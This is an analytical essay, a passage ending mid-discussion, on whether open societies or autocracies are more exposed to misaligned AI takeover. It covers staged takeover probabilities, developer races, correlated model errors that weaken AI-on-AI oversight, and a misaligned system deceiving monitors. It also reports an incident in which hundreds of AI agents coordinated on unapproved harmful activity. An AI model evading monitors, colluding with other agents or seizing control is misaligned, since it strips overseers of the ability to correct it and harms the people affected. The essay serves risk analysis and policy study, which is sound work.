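# Whether pluralistic societies are as exposed to misaligned AI takeover as autocracies

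## What the comparison between open societies and autocracies is about

A misaligned AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend gain control of a society and people cannot regain it. Writers who take the possibility seriously disagree about which political systems are most exposed. The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives the best-known answer, arguing that dictatorships are the easiest for an AI to take over because it would have to gain control of only one ruler. Sceptics reply that open societies have weaknesses of their own. Competition between their companies can weaken human oversight, meaning people's ability to see what an AI system does, overrule it and shut it down. Open societies may also have many AI developers, any one of which can fail. Some of those developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public,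 so anyone with suitable hardware can run and change the models and nobody can recall them.

In this debate, an open or pluralistic society is one where competing parties, courts, firms, media and associations share power. Most such societies are democracies. In an autocracy, one person or a small group rules without effective checks or competitive elections.

### What counts as a takeover

An AI system is misaligned if its behavior tends to conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. A system can be misaligned without being hostile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

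Policy documents use the term "loss of control" more often than "takeover". It is broader and looser, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition of it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably. A company could lose control in that sense for only a few hours. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition, in which the systems must operate outside anyone's control and regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" as critical, and in a takeover regaining control is impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues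 that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. If a country's power grid and government collapsed in that way, it would be a catastrophe but not a takeover.

A takeover can also happen without looking like a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a case in which officials still sign policies, but machine-run infrastructure determines which policies are feasible. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as humans losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of restoring it. They note that people might remain alive and prosperous throughout. Handing decisions to machines does not meet this definition as long as people can still take them back.

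A human ruler who uses obedient AI to crush all opposition is a different case from a takeover by misaligned AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call this a misuse catastrophe, which they say generally depends on the AI being aligned, at least with the person giving the orders. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, partly reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), lists both a global takeover by AIs with goals contrary to humanity's and a seizure of power by a group of people using AI among the worst foreseeable dangers. The routes to these outcomes can look much alike, and *AI-enabled coups* describes the two threat models as pretty similar.

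Comparisons of political systems should treat AI takeover and human tyranny separately, because autocracies already concentrate power in few hands, and counting human tyranny as a form of AI takeover would largely settle the comparison by definition. Some policies also reduce one risk while increasing the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that publishing a powerful model's weights makes aligned deployment harder to ensure, while keeping such models in a few hands risks a massive concentration of power. But the two risks are connected. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that AI could turn liberal democracies authoritarian, and such countries would then also have an autocracy's exposure to misaligned systems.

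### Harari's claim

Harari made the argument in his book *Nexus* (2024) and repeated it in a WIRED essay and several interviews. It starts from how information flows. In a dictatorship, information travels to a central hub, where one person decides and sends orders back out. In a democracy, companies, associations and individuals make most decisions without guidance from the capital. Whoever controls the person at the hub of a dictatorship therefore controls the whole network.

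Harari told Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, whereas powerful subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. Autocrats tend to be paranoid, and the people around them have long known how to exploit it. A dictator who adopts advanced AI acquires a subordinate that is more powerful than he is and that he cannot intimidate in the usual ways. He cannot send it to the gulag, as Robinson notes in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*. Harari's book, quoted in SuperSummary's *Nexus*, therefore calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield".

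In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says that an AI that learned to manipulate the US president could still face resistance from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press, large companies and non-governmental organisations. To take over an authoritarian network, he says, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

There are really two claims here. One is about capture: a single target is easier to win over than many. The other is about correction. Democracies have elections, courts and free media that can find and undo mistakes made at the centre, while a centralised regime that puts its faith in a fallible AI has no comparable way back. A society could be hard to capture and still slow to correct its errors, or the reverse, so each claim needs its own evidence. (Whether American institutions would in fact stop a capable AI is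 a further question.)

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) also argues that AI threatens autocrats. It says that autonomous agents could undermine an authoritarian government, act seditiously and break its laws, and that the government would be unable to punish them. Harari's version depends on a condition. He said in a public conversation that the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people higher up.

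The argument starts with a dangerous AI system already close to the ruler and does not address which kind of country was more likely to build it. Most of the sceptical reply concerns that omission.

### How strong the sceptical reply is meant to be

Some of the sceptic's material comes from Harari himself, who told Gardels that the real danger lies in "AI bureaucrats", the countless systems at work inside banks, hospitals, schools and armies, which nobody could switch off all at once. Open societies have these systems too. The OECD's *Yuval Noah Harari Warns of AI Manipulation in Rights and Policy Debates* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he warned that AI might soon sway the public debate over whether machines should have rights and gain influence over economic policy. That danger is greatest in countries where public debate decides policy.

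A sceptic might conclude from such observations that open societies and autocracies are equally exposed. This is the most ambitious version of the sceptic's claim and the hardest to defend, because it requires the total exposure of each to be roughly the same, and nobody has measured either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that once somebody releases a sufficiently powerful model with the goal of disempowering humanity, social arrangements will by assumption be unable to constrain it. Both types of society would then be equally unable to stop it, and no measurement would be needed to show this. But this argument covers only sudden takeovers, and they consider the social context crucial when control slips away gradually. Even in the sudden case, one type of country might still be more likely to release the model in the first place.

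A more modest conclusion is that open societies and autocracies fail in different ways, which can be true whichever carries the greater risk overall. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues more generally that distributed systems handle systemic shocks poorly, while over-centralised ones create single points of failure, parts whose breakdown brings down the whole system.

The most modest version of the claim is that pluralism doesn't guarantee safety, and one workable route to a takeover is enough to establish it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean coup of 1973, in which the military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Human officers carried out that coup, so it is weak evidence about what an AI could do, but it shows how quickly long-established institutions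 can fall. Harari could accept all of this, because democracies could be far less vulnerable than dictatorships, as he says they are, and still not be safe.

### Four stages of a takeover

These conclusions are easier to tell apart if we divide the path to a takeover into stages:

1. Somebody builds or releases a dangerous system.
2. The system gains authority, because people grant it, or escapes human oversight.
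3. That foothold grows into control of the society.
4. People cannot reverse the result.

The *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions for loss of control, which fit the first half of this sequence. A system must have sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and both conditions belong to the first stage. It must also operate in an environment that gives it the opportunity, which belongs mostly to the second stage. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what people permit it to do.

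The overall probability is the product of the four:

P(takeover) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made this style of reasoning familiar in AI safety. He multiplied six conditional probabilities, ranging from 40 to 95 percent, and got roughly 5 percent for an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070, while stressing that the numbers were subjective and unstable. The multiplication is exact. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that each probability already assumes the earlier stages have happened, so the product follows from the chain rule of probability. If a stage offers several independent routes, the chance of passing it is one minus the chance that every route fails. For example, two routes with a 20 percent chance each give a 36 percent chance of passing.

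The word "given" matters because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, safeguards at different stages may share infrastructure, information or mistaken assumptions and so fail together, which engineers call common-cause failure. An AI that has already deceived its developer's monitors is probably better than average at deceiving a regulator's, and the third probability has to reflect that.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

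| Stage | Open society | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous system built or released | 40% | 10% |
| 2. Gains authority or escapes oversight | 50% | 50% |
| 3. Grows into control of the society | 10% | 50% |
| 4. People cannot reverse it | 50% | 80% |
| **Takeover** | **1%** | **2%** |

In this example, the open society is four times as likely to produce the dangerous system, but its total risk is half the autocracy's because its institutions reduce the risk more at the later stages. The sceptic would be right that the pattern of risk differs and that pluralism does not guarantee safety, but wrong that the two societies are equally exposed. If the open society's chance of producing the system were 80 percent, the totals would match, so evidence about a single stage cannot decide the comparison.

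### Home-grown and imported risk

A country can also fall to a system that it had no part in building. Applying Harari's ideas, Brian Martin writes in *AI futures* (2026) that a pluralist system, with its many nodes, can keep AI in check, whereas centralist states such as Russia and China are more likely to hand decisions over to it, and the resulting manipulation could spread more widely. AI systems can also spread from democracies to autocracies. An open-weight model that a company in a democracy publishes may be running in an autocrat's ministry a month later.

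We therefore need to ask separately how much a country adds to the danger everyone faces, and how likely its own people are to lose control, wherever the AI comes from. Harari's "shield" belongs to all of humanity, so it concerns the first question, while his list of American institutions concerns the second. If a takeover in one country would spread to the rest, the least careful participant would determine everyone's risk (a weakest-link risk), and good courts at home would offer limited protection.

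The distinction matters for the sceptic too. If dangerous systems cross borders easily, the first stage is much the same for every country, and the difference in exposure comes from the later stages, where Harari's argument is strongest. Having many careless developers would still count heavily against an open society, but mainly as a danger it creates for the world. This probably overstates the case somewhat, since a system built at home may start with better access to local infrastructure and more trust from local officials.

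Many countries have no frontier developer, meaning an organisation that trains models among the most capable of their time. These countries can still be exposed because they use AI. The *International AI Safety Report* puts adoption above 50 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore and below 10 percent in many lower-income economies, using estimates based largely on Microsoft Windows users.

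### Regime type and the number of developers

Whether a country is a democracy or an autocracy is a separate question from how many developers build its leading AI models. The Communist Party governs China without competitive elections, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and other companies compete to build the country's leading models. If competition leads developers to cut corners on safety, it can do so in China as well as in the United States. A democracy, perhaps under pressure from its security services, might gather its frontier work into a centralised AI project, a single organisation that the government runs or closely directs.

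Harari's argument depends on how many centres of political power an AI would have to overcome, while much of the sceptic's argument depends on how many organisations build advanced AI. Either number can change without the other, so evidence that AI races are dangerous counts against pluralism only to the extent that pluralistic societies have more developers racing or restrain them less. Part of the race is international in any case. One reply to the essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* counts dozens of serious actors across rival jurisdictions and predicts that several independent actors will control advanced AI, rather than just one.

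The number of AI developers is a poor measure of how many systems a society depends on. Sienicki and Sienicki note that when essential institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure, their failures may be correlated. Thousands of separately run firms could therefore inherit the same flaw at the same time.

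## How risk adds up with one developer and with many

Adding developers can make a society safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safety requires all of them to be careful or only one. Economists worked out this difference for public goods, which are benefits, such as a stable climate, that reach everyone and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for the rest. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company pays for its own precautions while the benefits go to everyone.

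### Weakest links and best shots

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted public goods by how individual efforts combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates his three types with the defence of a city:

- **Summed:** the city's safety depends on the overall strength of its wall, so every builder's effort adds to the total.
- **Weakest-link:** attackers will climb the wall at its lowest point, so only the least effort counts.
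- **Best-shot:** the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

In Varian's model, people free ride on summed and best-shot goods, leaving all the work to whoever gains most from the good relative to the cost of providing it. With a weakest-link good, nobody has a reason to do more than the least motivated participant, who therefore sets the level for everyone. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory on volunteers and found the least free riding on weakest-link goods and the most on best-shot goods, as the theory predicts.

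In Varian's model, when participants differ in how hard they find it to be careful, adding more of them makes summed systems more reliable. It makes weakest-link systems less reliable, because the least careful member of a larger group is likely to be even less careful. Adding identical participants to a weakest-link system changes nothing, so the added risk comes from variation between participants, which tends to increase with their number.

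AI safety is a different type of public good at different stages of a takeover. At the first stage, when somebody builds or releases a dangerous system, it is mostly a weakest-link good, because nine careful developers cannot make up for a tenth who releases a lethal system. Knowledge about safety is closer to a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model, the others can copy it. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety methods also make AI more capable, which gives countries a reason to keep them private.

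At the second stage, a system gains authority or escapes oversight. Inside one organisation, a single monitor that raises the alarm may be enough if somebody acts on it, so the organisation's checks form a best-shot good. Across organisations, protection again depends on the weakest link, since the system needs only one employer that trusts it too much. Resistance at the third stage is probably a mixture of a summed good and a best-shot good. Undoing the result at the fourth stage could also depend on the weakest link. If copies of the system run in many data centres and people must shut down every one, a single holdout can keep the system running.

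Having many developers increases a society's risk of misaligned AI takeover mainly at the start of the process, but having many independent checks reduces that risk later.

### The chance that at least one developer fails

Suppose that each of n developers has the same probability p of releasing a dangerous system over some period, and that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. As with independent routes through a stage, the chance of at least one failure is one minus the chance that all n developers get through the period safely, which is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times:

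P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten developers each have a 2 percent chance of failure, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent, which leaves about an 18 percent chance of at least one failure. A single project would be safer than the ten together if its chance of failure were 5 percent, but more dangerous if it were 25 percent. To match the project at 5 percent, each of the ten would have to cut its own risk to about 0.5 percent. The inputs in this section's worked examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

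Real developers differ in how careful they are, and a single careless one can account for most of the combined risk. Nine developers at 1 percent and one at 10 percent again give a combined risk of about 18 percent. Removing the careless developer would bring it below 9 percent, while making the other nine perfectly safe would leave it at 10. For the weakest-link case, Varian concludes that making parties pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were, does not generally produce the right level of effort. A negligence rule can, because it sets a standard of care for everybody and makes whoever falls below it pay.

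The formula also holds p fixed while n changes, but in practice competition might change both. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, for example, splitting an industry into more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

The assumption of independence matters too, in a direction that is easy to get wrong. Suppose each of the ten developers still has a 2 percent risk, but some of that risk comes from a flaw they all share, such as a training method that every one of them uses and that turns out to produce deceptive models:

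| Source of each developer's 2% risk | At least one of ten fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely its own mistakes | 18% | Practically 0% |
| Half its own mistakes, half a shared flaw | 11% | 1% |
| Entirely a shared flaw | 2% | 2% |

Similarity between developers therefore makes failure less frequent but more widespread. Sceptics who argue that open societies have many developers who might each fail partly undercut that point if they also argue that those developers are all alike.

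### When the most optimistic developer decides

One of ten developers can also endanger everyone without making a technical mistake. All ten might be careful and well-meaning but disagree about whether a system is safe to release. If each can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead. In a real case they cite, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin. He imported a dozen or two in 1859, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

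In their model, each agent's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful, an agent goes ahead only when the error is large enough to make it look beneficial. If each of n agents has probability p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is again 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, if the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the action's true value is −1, each agent has a 16 percent chance of misjudging it, and with four agents there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one acts. The agents' estimates are unbiased and they all want the common good, so better motives would not solve the problem.

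The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides and too few good ideas go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A country that let any one of many bodies stop the release of an AI system would be better protected against dangerous releases, but would also lose some safe and useful ones.

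*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the result depends on agents following their first impressions. A more thoughtful agent would notice that its choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others probably thought the action harmful, so it has reason to distrust its own optimism. In the essay's example, there are 15 agents whose impressions are right 75 percent of the time. In equilibrium, an agent with a favourable impression acts only about 15 percent of the time. The essay's formulas then give about a 43 percent chance that somebody takes a harmful step, compared with 99 percent if everyone follows first impressions. If the agents decided by majority vote, the chance would fall below 2 percent.

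Bostrom and colleagues discuss this kind of reasoning but question how practical it is. They also suggest that agents share their evidence and deliberate together before acting. Developers can also profit from being first, which gives them a further reason to go ahead that neither analysis includes.

The contrast between 99 percent and 2 percent is important for the comparison of political systems, because both figures describe the same 15 agents. A society with many developers suffers the full curse only if it leaves each of them free to decide alone. If it requires outside approval before a release, it can keep its many developers and still decide collectively. (The vote works this well only if the voters' errors are independent.)

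### Safeguards that fail together

Adding safeguards reduces risk when any one of them can stop a dangerous system. Suppose there are five independent checks and each misses the danger half the time. All five miss it with probability 0.5^5, or about 3 percent, so a single check would have to catch about 97 percent of dangers to do as well. Several mediocre safeguards can therefore outperform a very good one, which is the core of the mathematical case for pluralism.

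Now add a 30 percent chance of a shared flaw that defeats all five at once. The checks might all rely on the same AI model to read the evidence, for instance. If s is the probability of the shared flaw, q is each check's chance of failing without it, and m is the number of checks, then:

P(all fail) = s + (1 − s) × q^m

With these numbers, the result is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.03, or about 32 percent, ten times the earlier figure. Doubling the number of checks to ten would lower it only to 30 percent, because the total can never fall below s. Halving the chance of a shared flaw would lower it to 18 percent.

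The shared flaw also raises each check's failure rate to 65 percent, but correcting for this hardly changes the result. If we improve the checks until each again fails 50 percent of the time overall, the chance that they all fail together is still 30 percent.

Engineers encountered common-cause failure well before modern AI. They had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, assuming the teams would make different mistakes. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested that assumption and showed that separately produced versions can fail together.

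Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, applies the shared-flaw formula to language models and proves that testing safeguards in pairs cannot reveal how often they will all fail. For example, if three checks each fail half the time and any two of them fail independently, all three might fail together a quarter of the time or never, depending on how the three are related. Testing them two at a time would give the same results in both cases.

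### How alike AI systems are

Researchers have measured the similarity of AI systems mostly by comparing their mistakes, since two good models will agree on correct answers anyway. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture were more alike. So were more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

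Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the mistakes of 130 models also grew more alike as the models became more capable. This held even though they compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers, partly so that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) would not distort the result. They also had nine models grade other models' answers, and the graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. This is a direct problem for oversight because developers increasingly use one AI system to check another.

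Other studies have found much the same in different kinds of task:

- **Forecasting:** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three rival companies, on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. Human forecasters typically score between 0.1 and 0.3.
- **Rough numerical estimates:** in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), averaging 15 small models should have cut their bias almost fourfold if their biases had been independent. In one comparison it did not cut the bias at all.
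- **Mathematics:** Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 problems, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to how often each pair of models failed together had predicted 2.3 percent.

Chen's result bears most directly on the sum for safeguards because it counts cases in which everything fails at once. It also includes much newer models than the 2025 studies. But it rests on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a problem that defeats every model. The results also depended on the question format. When Chen gave models graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, every model failed on 10 of 79. An overseer who must work out what a system is up to, with no list of possible answers, is in a situation closer to the test without options.

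Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated errors would affect a market with many separate decision-makers. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with around 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people independently. Some of the overlap in rankings must reflect real differences between applicants rather than shared error, but applicants still had far fewer than twenty independent chances.

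It is less clear why models resemble each other. They learn from overlapping data, their developers use similar methods, and distillation can pass one model's behavior to another. But in a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found only that the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that switching to a different architecture might not be enough to restore diversity. Developers can also share suppliers. If several rent computers from one cloud provider, a security hole there could expose all of them, however different their models are.

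None of these studies measures whether AI systems would share dangerous goals. Two models could make the same mistakes in algebra, which are failures of ability, yet behave differently when they have a chance to escape oversight. They could also make different mistakes and behave the same way when they have that chance. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) mention a more relevant incident. In a 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of them refused. Tieman and Markou take this as a warning that a population of near-identical agents can fail together, but it is weaker evidence about agents from rival developers.

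Similarity between models is also not total. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, worse than the best single model at 91 percent. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98 percent of the questions. A safety system that investigates every lone objection could use correct minority answers that a majority vote would discard, but it would also raise many false alarms.

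A society can also choose a diverse group of models. Tieman and Markou developed a way to estimate how differently two models produce their answers, and used it to pick groups of five from 38 models. When these groups voted, they gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. The gain is modest, but it shows that a society with many developers has different models to choose from. A society with one developer could have the same choice, but only if it deliberately built several different models.

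### One careful project or many developers

On the arithmetic alone, one project is safer when its chance of failure is lower than the combined chance for the developers it would replace. In the example with ten developers at 2 percent each, the combined chance is about 18 percent, so a single project could be several times as risky as any one of them and still be safer than all ten together. But it would be hard to know whether that project was careful, particularly once the people best placed to criticise it all worked for it.

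Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one Western project with several for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A single project would be under less pressure to race Western rivals. It would also have fewer security systems for an attacker to break into and more money to protect them, though it might attract more serious attacks. With several projects, rival developers have both the expertise and the motive to expose one another's bad practices, and they sometimes compete to look safer. The paper tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good. That conclusion rests mainly on the danger of people concentrating power rather than on takeover by misaligned AI. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would not reduce the risk of AI takeover much.

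Democracies and autocracies can each end up with one AI developer or many. An autocrat's single project might combine the weaknesses of both arrangements if officials are afraid to report problems and no outside developer can find them.

Another good objection to this way of counting is that the formula for many developers treats every failure as equally bad, when one failure among ten may be small. A developer with a tenth of an industry's computing power might release a dangerous system that the other developers can contain. Suppose a failure at one of the ten leads to takeover 10 percent of the time, while a failure at the single project, which controls far more resources and has no rivals, does so 60 percent of the time. The ten developers then carry a total takeover risk of about 2 percent, while the single project, with its 5 percent chance of failure, carries a risk of 3 percent. With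 these failure rates, many developers become the safer choice once the single project's failures are roughly four times as likely as theirs to end in takeover. This supports pluralism only if failures stay small. If one escaped system could copy itself everywhere within days, the size of the company that built it would hardly matter.

Everyone may also learn from a small failure. Blomquist and colleagues cite the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which led to safety improvements in the United States and eventually contributed to international standards, and they describe similar histories in aviation and food safety. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model this kind of learning with two firms that decide whether to release an AI system early or wait and test it. If one releases early, everybody learns whether its system is safe, and an unsafe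 system comes off the market. The second firm learns more from the first when their technologies are more alike, so similarity makes a single failure more informative, although it is harmful when safeguards have to back one another up.

In the model, firms can withdraw an unsafe system, which is realistic for most product failures but not for a takeover. The failure is also visible, whereas a misaligned system might behave well until it had a good chance of success. And one developer's failure can help the others only if they learn from it before they put systems with the same flaw into use. Choi and colleagues find that each firm may hold back in the hope of learning from its rival's release, but also that the advantage of being first can push both to release early. In that case neither has time to learn from the other's mistake.

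## What models of an AI race say about the number of competitors

How careful a developer is depends partly on who else is racing. A company that would test a system for a year if it had no rivals might test for only a month if one were close behind. Economists and philosophers who have built formal models of this pressure generally find that two rivals behave more dangerously than a single developer, but they disagree about whether additional competitors make things worse.

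### Cutting corners to finish first

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

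A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

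s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if that is smaller

This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams the risk is 80 percent, because each has only a one-in-five chance of winning and so has less to lose from making its own victory riskier. Halving the enmity would eliminate the risk with two teams and reduce it to 60 percent with five.

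Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can be dangerous. Their formulas give these risks when enmity is at its maximum and μ = 2, so that differences in skill matter more than they did in the previous example:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety level is then its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. If the two are bitter rivals, with e equal to 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80 percent risk of disaster.

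In this model, extra teams make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

The best score always wins in this model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead let the weaker of two states win sometimes. How often it wins depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the odds. They found that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races. In their main numerical example, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.2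 gives about a 77 percent chance of winning. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer because states often discover that they are far apart in capability and compete less.

Their historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's arsenal of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, and by 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. So a secretive state can make an open one race harder than the facts justify.

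Emery-Xu and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because each state's caution puts only itself at a disadvantage but benefits its rival too.

### How much delay a racing lab will accept

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures the pressure of a race in months. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Another 5 percent always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab, which Gan interprets as the result of misalignment, destroys the value of every lab.

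The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent over a year. Delay usually reduces the total probability because safety research continues during the delay and makes every later, more capable system less dangerous. Gan calls the reduction from one more month of delay the "value of a month." In the main scenario, this value is high when labs are moving fast and shrinks as they slow down, so labs slow until the value of another month no longer outweighs what they lose by waiting.

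A group of labs acting as one would accept another month of delay whenever it cut the total hazard by at least r, the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later. A lab in a race demands a larger cut:

Nr + κ(N − 1)Π / (Π + NB)

- **N** is the number of labs.
- **r** is the monthly discount rate.
- **κ** (kappa) measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning.
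- **Π** is the prize for commercial leadership, which only one lab gets.
- **B** is what each lab is worth if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins the prize.

The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains by saving a month with the harm it counts:

1. Its rewards arrive a month earlier, which is worth r.
2. Its odds of winning the prize improve. When all the labs are level, each has a 1/N chance, and a month's head start raises a lab's expected payoff by a proportion κ(N − 1)Π / (Π + NB), divided by N.
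3. Its speed endangers the value of all N labs, but it counts only its own loss, or 1/N of the harm. Multiplying the gains in steps 1 and 2 by N puts them on the same scale as the full harm and gives the formula.

In step 3, the lab ignores part of the danger its speed creates because that part falls on others. This ignored harm is called the hazard externality.

In Gan's main scenario, r is 0.25 percent a month, the prize is three times B, and κ is 0.075, which means that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. For three labs, the first part of the formula is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75 percent. The second is 0.075 × 2 × 3/6, or 7.5 percent. Together they make about 8.3 percent a month. If there is only one lab, N − 1 is zero and the formula leaves only r, the same as for labs under a common rule:

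| Labs | Hazard cut demanded for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

In the model, adding a second lab raises the chance of catastrophe by 47 percentage points, a third raises it by another 22, and a fourth by another 6. A fifth has no effect because the labs are already going as fast as the model allows.

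These percentages are a scenario, not a forecast, and the informative part is how they change when the number of labs or the rules change. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent for three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability. The scenario also assumes a very dangerous technology. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent, a much smaller improvement in percentage points. If that chance is below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits the assumed speed, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would make labs go faster. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

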